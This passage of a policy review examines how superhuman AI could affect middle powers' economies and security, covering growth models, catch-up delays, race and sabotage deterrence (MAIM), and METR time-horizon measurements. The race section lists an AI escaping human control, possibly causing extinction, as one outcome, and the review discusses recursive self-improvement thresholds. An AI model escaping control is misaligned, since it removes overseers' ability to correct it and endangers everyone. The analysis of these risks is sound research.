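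To stop this, the American government would have to block many sales that American companies wanted to make. This would make the United States poorer to keep others further behind, and shutting out fellow democracies would offend many Americans. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to block copying. He sees two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might extend their controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind, or a small group might seize power in the leading country and use AI to run the government and the economy. He says he is least sure about this part of the argument.

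Copying also takes time. If technology in the leading country moved at 100 times today's pace, a rival six months behind would be 50 years behind by today's standards. If human engineers took a year to work out how a new robot was built, the robot would be long obsolete by the time they finished. But if those engineers could use AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying would speed up along with invention, and they would already know that the robot could be built. A follower's ability to copy would then depend on its access to AI. If a country lost that access, its firms would have to do without the best AI and would also find it harder to imitate what the leader's firms made with it.

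The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 100 people had equal shares of output, any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer never to start. Davidson isn't persuaded, mainly because a bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that wouldn't set any smaller faction apart, and because a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. The second reason doesn't help a middle power in an international bloc. If Canada joined one led by the United States, no government above the members could prevent a second split, and Canada would probably be on the losing side.

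Even a leader that got far ahead might lose its lead, because technology presumably has limits. As the leader approached them, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader might prevent this by taking resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would make its temporary lead permanent. This is very speculative, but without something like it, the economic argument supports a long lead, not necessarily a permanent one.

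### Slow tasks and the limits to growth

Most economists don't expect growth anything like this. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who in 2024 multiplied the share of work that AI would take over within ten years by the average cost saving. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts his result at less than 0.1 percentage points a year of extra growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). For total output, which also counts extra investment, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the midpoint of his estimates as 1.25 percent over the decade.

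Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that some of Acemoglu's empirical choices were too pessimistic, and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, seven times Acemoglu's 0.1. Neither estimate implies that adopting AI late would be catastrophic for a middle power. A country that got the extra growth ten years late would be about 1 percent poorer than it might have been under Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7 percent poorer under Aghion and Bunel's. But both estimates cover a single decade and assume that AI does only part of people's work, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all of it.

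Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have a more general argument for expecting slow growth. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that improve slowly, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres.

How tightly these tasks constrain output depends on how easily people can substitute one for another, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero there is no substitution at all. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

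(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

for any σ below 1. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by about 18 percent.

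These results are surprisingly small, but the second depends heavily on σ. When σ is one half, automating the same third of the economy raises output by 50 percent, and when it is three quarters, output more than triples. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti support their choice of σ with historical evidence, and it may well be right for today's economy. It's less clear that it would hold in an economy where very capable AI was looking for ways around each bottleneck.

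They also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce new ideas as well as goods. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth speeds up, but only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In this simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks.

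So the same model produces either a slight acceleration or an explosion in growth, depending mainly on how fast machines improve. The numbers are marked as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak, gives 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fast case. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. His figure is one person's guess, but the objection is fair because the model is calibrated on computers, which took decades to spread.

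Weak links are less reassuring about security. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they may delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. Someone with AI that is superhuman only at software could attack a country's banks long before that AI made anyone much richer.

### Models in which growth explodes

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that yields much faster growth. The modelled economy has several research sectors, and progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better software helps people design better chips, and better chips can run more software. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because new ideas tend to become harder to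 find. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. This is their main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, who agree that growth could explode once the last weak links disappear but expect some to remain for a long time.

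We can test part of this now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard it is to find the next improvement, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent, and raises it by another 0.5 percent through more capable AI. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows over time. If the second figure were 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

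The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. So as of September 2026, AI progress probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration, but it wasn't very far from the threshold. The 9 percent estimate depends partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change this conclusion.

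Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that most growth models let research speed up without limit as researchers are added, even though some steps have to wait for others and extra researchers can't shorten a year-long experiment to an afternoon. It still says automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but perhaps later than the models imply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI must become cheaper to run as well as more capable, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed and cannot sustain exponential growth. Electricity and chip manufacturing also impose physical limits, and the *GATE* paper (2025) acknowledges that its large model of AI automation doesn't fully capture them.

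Fast progress in AI research also does not necessarily lead to fast economic growth. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI, from the broad ones that most work requires. If rapid gains were limited to narrow abilities, the leading country's models might improve very quickly while its factories and hospitals changed slowly. A middle power would then have more time than one might expect from news of AI progress, though perhaps not in cyber-defence.

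### Leaders and followers

Few growth models of AI include more than one country, and those that do mostly assume that followers can get the technology eventually. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) covers the OECD and G20 economies and assumes that AI will spread about as fast as computers and the internet did. It projects that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country.

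Countries that adopt slowly still gain in this model, because AI makes their imports cheaper and their firms can learn how to use AI from trading partners that adopted it earlier. But a country that relies on other countries' progress gains only moderately, because its exporters become less competitive. This is good evidence for an adoption-first strategy over importing passively, as long as growth stays in this range. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) likewise argues that whether poorer countries catch up will depend more on their capacity to use new knowledge than on access to AI.

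A simpler model allows for much faster growth. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poor countries follow the same path ten years later. The gap widens until both are growing at 18 percent, because the leading economies grow faster until then. After that, it stays constant. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note on the same model, gives the final gap as e^(BD), where B is the extra growth from AI and D is the delay in years. With 16 extra percentage points of growth and a ten-year delay, the follower ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay.

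The author had countries like Mali in mind, but a middle power would probably be much less than ten years late. The same formula gives the cost of shorter delays. The right-hand column uses growth of 7.7 percent a year, the note's figure for the case where machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do.

| Delay | Income without the delay as a multiple of income with it, at 18% growth | The same, at 7.7% growth |
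|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| 5 years | 2.23 | 1.33 |
| 10 years | 4.95 | 1.77 |

A country two years late in the faster case would therefore be about 27 percent poorer than it might have been. That is a serious loss, but the country would still be getting richer faster than any country ever has. It could keep the delay short by making AI cheap to use. In the model, the delay grows with anything that makes machines expensive relative to workers, such as tariffs, costly finance, unreliable power or too few engineers. If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines cost twice as much relative to labour is three years late.

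The gap freezes only because growth stops accelerating, and on a superexponential path it keeps widening. If a follower were on the same path as the larger economy in Davidson's example, but two years behind, the leader would stand at 80 and the follower at 50 in year 30. By year 33, they would stand at 800 and 114. The leader would have gone from less than twice the follower's size to seven times its size, even though the follower was still only two years behind.

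What happens afterwards is uncertain. The Coefficient Giving post describes four possibilities: growth stays high and the gap persists, the boost fades and the follower catches up, growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens rapidly, or followers start to grow faster than the leader. The last is best for a middle power, but it requires growth to come mainly from ideas that followers can copy rather than from expensive machines they have to buy. In either case, middle powers are better placed than Mali because they already own many machines.

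*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI development itself, with a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. How long the follower takes to catch up depends on how technology spreads between them, while the leader's speed preserves its lead. The baseline model ends the takeoff period when the first country reaches the final milestone, which the paper acknowledges is an assumption. The model therefore can't show whether the second country to arrive suffers lasting harm, which is what a middle power most needs to know.

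The US Council of Economic Advisers argued in January 2026 that AI was likely to widen the gaps between countries and that the United States would benefit most, according to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*. The council advises the president, so it had some reason to favor this conclusion, but the prediction is consistent with the leader-and-follower model if other countries adopt AI late.

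### Who keeps the gains

A country can use AI as early and as widely as anyone and still see most of the gains go abroad. Davidson gives the example of an American AI that shows workers in a German factory how to build much better robots, with Germany supplying the workers, buildings and machines. If only one company sells such an AI, it could charge the German firm far more than the AI costs to run. If several American companies sell equally good AI, competition will push the price close to that cost, and the German firm may keep most of the gains.

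Suppose the best AI would add 100 million euros a year to the factory's earnings, the best open-weight model would add 70 million, and either costs 5 million to run. These invented figures illustrate how the alternatives affect the price.

| | With an open-weight model available | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing sellers | 95 million | 95 million |
| One seller charging all it can | 65 million | 0 |
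| Supply cut off | 65 million | 0 |

The table shows what the factory keeps. A single seller can charge at most 35 million, because at any higher price the factory would do better with the open-weight model. The frontier premium therefore limits how much the seller can take, but if the factory has no alternative, the seller can take nearly everything.

The bottom two rows are the same because a monopolist that charged the highest possible price would leave the factory no better off than a cut-off would. A country in that position would already have lost most of what it feared losing, even though its access was never interrupted. In practice, the outcome would be less extreme, because sellers rarely know what each customer would pay and customers would refuse a deal that left them nothing. Still, the comparison suggests that competition between suppliers deserves as much attention from ministers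 as the risk of an embargo.

The factory has some bargaining power too. ASML could refuse to share what it knows with the first company to develop human-level AI, and wait for the second. An ordinary car-parts maker could not, because the AI company could go to another one. German firms also compete with one another, so if they all get the same AI cheaply, they will cut their prices, and much of the gain will go to their customers, many of them abroad.

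The weak links that keep growth moderate also help adopters, because they spread the gains more widely. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, when one kind of task becomes very cheap and the others don't, spending on it shrinks as a share of the economy, and the income goes to whoever does the tasks that are still scarce. If AI makes thinking abundant while factories and skilled manual workers remain scarce, factory owners and those workers will do well in any country. If machines can eventually do every task, however, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. A country would then have to own or tax robots, data centres or land, because its people would earn almost nothing from their work.

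Davidson expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are already outside it. He also asks whether American companies might buy those factories over time. If they did, Germany, for example, could still tax what the factories on its territory produced, but the after-tax profits would leave the country. A middle power that wanted to share in very fast growth might therefore do better to buy shares in AI companies and keep ownership of its industrial firms than to train a model that nobody chose to use.

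All this assumes that the seller wants to maximise its profits. A company that controlled both the best AI and the products made with it would have a reason to stop German firms from using that AI to copy the products. Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of machines would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake it, but he estimated that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself a great deal.

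A government that controlled supply might not care about profits. It could let its allies buy AI cheaply, tax exports to everyone else, or forbid AI companies to help foreign firms build certain products. Each policy would cost its own companies money and might drive their customers to Chinese suppliers, so the government would choose it only if it valued some other goal above income. Adopters can expect a good share of even very fast growth when several sellers compete and nobody restricts them, but if one company or government decides who gets the AI, they get what it chooses to leave them or what they can earn with the next best model.

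## Strategic models: whether the first country to superhuman AI could dominate the rest

A middle power that ends up much poorer than the leading country can still govern itself, but it might lose that independence if the leader could turn better AI into overwhelming force. No country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, so researchers have no case to study. Instead, they make assumptions about how governments and AI would behave and work out what follows.

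### How a lead could become decisive

The argument starts with AI that can do AI research, because whoever has the best AI would then also improve it fastest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together they would nominally equal a million researchers. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a rival a few months behind would be years behind at today's pace. This assumes that slow steps, such as making chips or running long experiments, don't hold the leader back.

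The leader then has to turn research into military strength, of which Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel out nuclear weapons as well, perhaps because AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or stop every incoming missile. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the gain has to come suddenly, since other states could roughly keep up with a gradual one.

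The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being a single step ahead would be enough to dominate. If today's AI is at level 1, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29.

The lead is decisive only if rivals fail to counter it in time by stealing or copying the leader's model, sabotaging the project or going to war. The leader must also keep control of its own AI, because otherwise no country has the advantage.

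Most of this literature is about the United States and China, but a middle power would be easier to dominate. Subnuclear dominance would be enough against Canada or South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, even if China could still resist the leading country.

### A race with three endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) applies the argument to superpowers in a race. The model assumes that no international agreement stops them from developing dangerous AI, and that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. It also assumes that every strategically important capability then depends on a single factor, how good a country's strongest AI is at AI research. This last assumption is the boldest, since it means that population, geography, industry and allies, which are most of what a middle power has, have very little effect on the result.

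If AI that can overwhelm everyone else proves feasible, the race ends in one of three ways:

- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a major war.
- The AI escapes human control, with results that could include human extinction.

Because the leader's advantage keeps widening, the list omits a tie in which two superpowers reach the same level and neither can dominate the other.

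In this model, a middle power that adopts AI, builds its own, or does both is still at the winner's mercy. Adoption may make its firms and hospitals work much better, but that is no defence against a state with overwhelming military AI. Adoption may even weaken its position if AI stops improving before any state gains that advantage, because a country loses diplomatic leverage when American or Chinese companies run large parts of its economy. The model also assumes that a middle power can't keep up in building AI, and since only the strongest AI counts, a national AI system two years behind the best would add almost nothing to its security.

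The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a milder version of the same problem. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes itself to data theft, restrictions on service and poor terms of trade. If it holds back to avoid these risks, the countries at the frontier may pull further ahead economically and militarily.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply the chips or equipment it needs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers would build their own supply chains within a handful of years, but a delay that long might decide the winner of a fast race. This gives these middle powers considerable leverage, although using it against one superpower helps the other.

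Nuclear weapons are of limited use for deterring another country from building superhuman AI. A government can impose sanctions gradually, but a nuclear threat is all or nothing, and nobody could say exactly which training run would justify carrying it out. Few people would therefore believe Britain if it threatened nuclear war over an American data centre.

### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers in this position may resort to what the same paper calls the Vassal's Wager, in which they ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the patron must develop overwhelming AI first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rivals. It must then respect the sovereignty of an ally that it no longer needs and that cannot resist it.

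Allying with a superpower is less foolish than the name suggests, because a neutral country faces most of the same dangers. If the United States lost control of a superintelligent AI, a neutral Japan would suffer just as much as an allied one, and it could not count on escaping a nearby war between superpowers. The alliance mainly affects how the winner would treat Japan and which superpower Japan would prefer to win. An ally probably does better on both counts if its side wins, though it may also become a target and has more to fear if its side loses. So the model gives a strong reason to fear the race and a much weaker one to leave an alliance. The obvious way to avoid these dangers is an agreement, which the model assumes is impossible, and this is why some campaigners want middle powers to press for a halt.

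A patron's promise to behave well may not bind whoever later holds power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent AI under human control would give the people who ran it unprecedented power at home and abroad, and would probably undermine American democracy. If so, a promise that Canada had obtained from an elected president would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI.

Forethought mentions an odd way to make a promise harder to break: putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to this, but it would give the weaker party a way to punish a breach, which an ordinary treaty would not do in this situation.

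### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to interrupt the race before anyone wins. They argue that no superpower would let another gain a monopoly on power, and that AI projects are easy to damage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then secretly degrade the training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still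 get in.

Past behaviour gives mixed support to the idea that states would sabotage a rival's AI programme. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet shows that states sometimes sabotage a rival's programme, but its target was a much weaker country. It is much harder to say whether a superpower would do the same to an equal over a danger that its own experts disagreed about.

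The two papers also differ on secrecy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a visible AI programme makes an attack more likely, because countries that are behind can tell when they have their last chance to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues want more visibility, including inspections, so that a state can confirm that a rival's data centre is running ordinary consumer services and leave it alone. Both claims may be right, since inspectors could find either ordinary services or a programme that rivals would attack.

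Sabotage would threaten a middle power's own AI project only if the project went well. Rivals would have little reason to attack a Korean model that was about as good as last year's Chinese ones. But Hendrycks and his co-authors say a state can expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the project poses an unacceptable risk. A Korean project that approached superintelligence might alarm both China and the United States, and Korea relies on the United States for its defence.

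In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Karl Mueller identifies three ways a government can avert such attacks. It can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reward the other side for holding back. Korea would struggle to protect its data centres from a superpower or to deter one with threats, so it would have to rely largely on reassurance, for example by accepting inspections or sharing the technology.

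Several middle powers building AI together would have more money but face much the same problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat an international consortium, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, as a variant of the attempt to monopolise advanced AI. The superpowers might see a successful consortium as another rival unless they joined it or could inspect it.

Sabotage could also give middle powers some influence. If a small team of hackers can ruin a training run, a country does not need a frontier model to threaten those who have one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* denies that middle powers can deter a superpower by themselves. This is probably because the superpower could retaliate, and the middle power would likely lose the fight. A middle power could make its attacks hard to punish by keeping them untraceable, but deterrence works only if the other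 side knows about the threat beforehand. A purely secret capability might therefore delay a project without discouraging anyone from starting it.

### When restraint is in a state's own interest

People who want their country to race often describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much this description depends on the score given to each outcome. Their scores are invented, and only the order matters.

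| Result for a country | The case for racing | Counting the dangers of a race | Also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race.

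Katzke and Futerman reach a firmer result by accepting the premise of the case for racing, that AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces. An AI that powerful would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They conclude that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. This is a trust dilemma, which reliable inspections could resolve.

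Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a state to do better by pausing than by racing. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between the two. Pausing here means putting safety first and giving up some speed, so a state that pauses can still win. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none.

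A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. Losing control gives both states −C, where C can be larger than 1 because a catastrophe may do much more harm than a victory does good.

If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

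If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and s is the 85 percent chance that a racer's AI stays under control. B measures the speed a racer gains and equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C for a pause.

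| | Either of two equal rivals | A frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning | Its laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals that put C at 1 will both race. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing, which it considers worth the extra danger. If they put C at 2, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is far ahead and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk.

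Restraint is therefore in a state's own interest when its leaders think losing control would be much worse than losing the race. A leader who thinks human extinction is hundreds of times worse than foreign domination will find all these thresholds low. One who thinks they are about equally bad will race against an equal. Reducing what the winner gains also makes restraint more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equal rivals who expect each other to pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. A superpower would make the race less tempting if it could credibly promise to share the benefits and not to dominate the loser.

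A game like this can show that a race follows from certain assumptions, but not that the numbers are right. Anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. Roussel and his co-authors base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously, and nobody has a good way to measure W or C. The game also ends as soon as one state succeeds, and neither player can attack the other. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

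Governments act on the harms they perceive, and Roussel and his co-authors think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which casts doubt on the assumption that there are two committed racers.

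Middle powers are not players in this game, though a catastrophe would harm them too. A middle power that built its own frontier project would become a third player. Based on earlier work, Roussel and his co-authors expect that more players would make restraint harder to sustain. By that reasoning, a successful Korean or British project could make the race more dangerous for Korea or Britain as well.

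### Nuclear weapons as protection

The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI will not end the protection that nuclear weapons provide. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle a small bomb into its country.

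Hendrycks and his co-authors, writing a few months before Fearon, allow for weapons that nobody can yet foresee. Fearon thinks policy analysis becomes pointless if one can imagine AI doing anything at all, but he concedes that he has no defence against AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His argument is convincing for the kinds of attack he describes, and it makes a strategic monopoly look considerably less likely than a smaller advantage.

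This is good news for China and, to some extent, for Britain and France, but it helps countries without nuclear weapons much less. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, and compares this to how drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Japan, South Korea and Canada rely on American nuclear protection, which would be of little use if they came to fear the United States. Even Britain buys its missiles from the United States. Forethought advises middle powers that have nuclear forces to preserve their ability to strike back, but that ability would not guarantee that American companies sell them AI.

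### Leads that leak away and armies that change slowly

A country's lead in AI may not last long enough to be decisive, because rivals can steal or imitate its models. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the highest level can keep out a well-resourced state's top-priority operations. A rival that steals the leader's model can get most of the way to the frontier in one operation, if it has the skill to run and improve the model. A rival can also catch up more slowly through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's, and this is legal or semi-legal.

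AI might also help the leader improve its security, and it is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Either way, a leak would be most useful to a country with enough chips to exploit it, usually the other superpower. Middle powers would gain less from a stolen AI model than from one that its maker published. A RAND model of competing blocs tracks how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some assumptions, but the gap grows irreversibly under others.

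Armies also take time to adopt new technology. In Fearon's example, even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, production methods, training and thousands of small decisions on which parts of an organisation disagree. Mueller expects militaries and economies to take more than a few years to integrate human-level AI widely. In that time, rivals can adapt and steal, and a middle power can buy or copy equipment.

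This objection is strong against sudden conquest on land but weaker against cyberwar, which doesn't need new factories. An AI that could break into an enemy's communications might help the leader's existing forces immediately. Fearon thinks such an asymmetry could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while, though he does not know whether it is realistic. Robots that built factories would shorten the other delays too, but only once there were enough robots.

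### Not knowing who is ahead

AI capability can't be counted by satellite the way missiles can. Rendall and his co-authors point out that tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Even a country with a real lead might not know whether that lead was decisive, which is a reason not to stake everything on it.

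That uncertainty could prevent a war or cause one. Roussel and his co-authors find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes restraint more attractive, because neither side is sure it could win a race to build it. But their model leaves out the option of attacking a rival, which real governments have. Mueller argues that leaders may launch a preventive attack if they believe, even wrongly, that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the long and confusing period before human-level AI is the most dangerous, and that getting through it faster and more openly might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

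A middle power choosing an ally has the same trouble telling who is ahead, usually with fewer spies and fewer people who have trained a frontier model. It would also have to choose early, because once the likely winner is obvious, that country may no longer need to offer anything in return for an alliance.

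## Measurements: how fast AI improves, how far open models lag and how slowly use spreads

A middle power can track how quickly AI models are improving, how soon comparable models become available for anyone to download, and how many firms use AI, even though it can't know who would win a race to superhuman AI. Researchers now publish estimates of all three several times a year, but the estimates are less precise than they look in charts.

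### The length of task an AI can do

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of pace. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and uses their times to measure how hard the tasks are. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In the model that METR (2026) described in March, the chance p that an AI completes a task is

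p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the AI succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Four of them show the trend.

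| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |

The horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019. It doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. This looks like acceleration, but the 89-day figure depends partly on which tasks METR used. On its older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

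After adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than January's fastest estimate, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that progress has slowed.

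The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do what an experienced employee who knows the project does in a day. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate its precision.

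### Why the longest readings are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of its roughly 230 tasks, 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It relied on estimates for the rest, and it found that about one estimate in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

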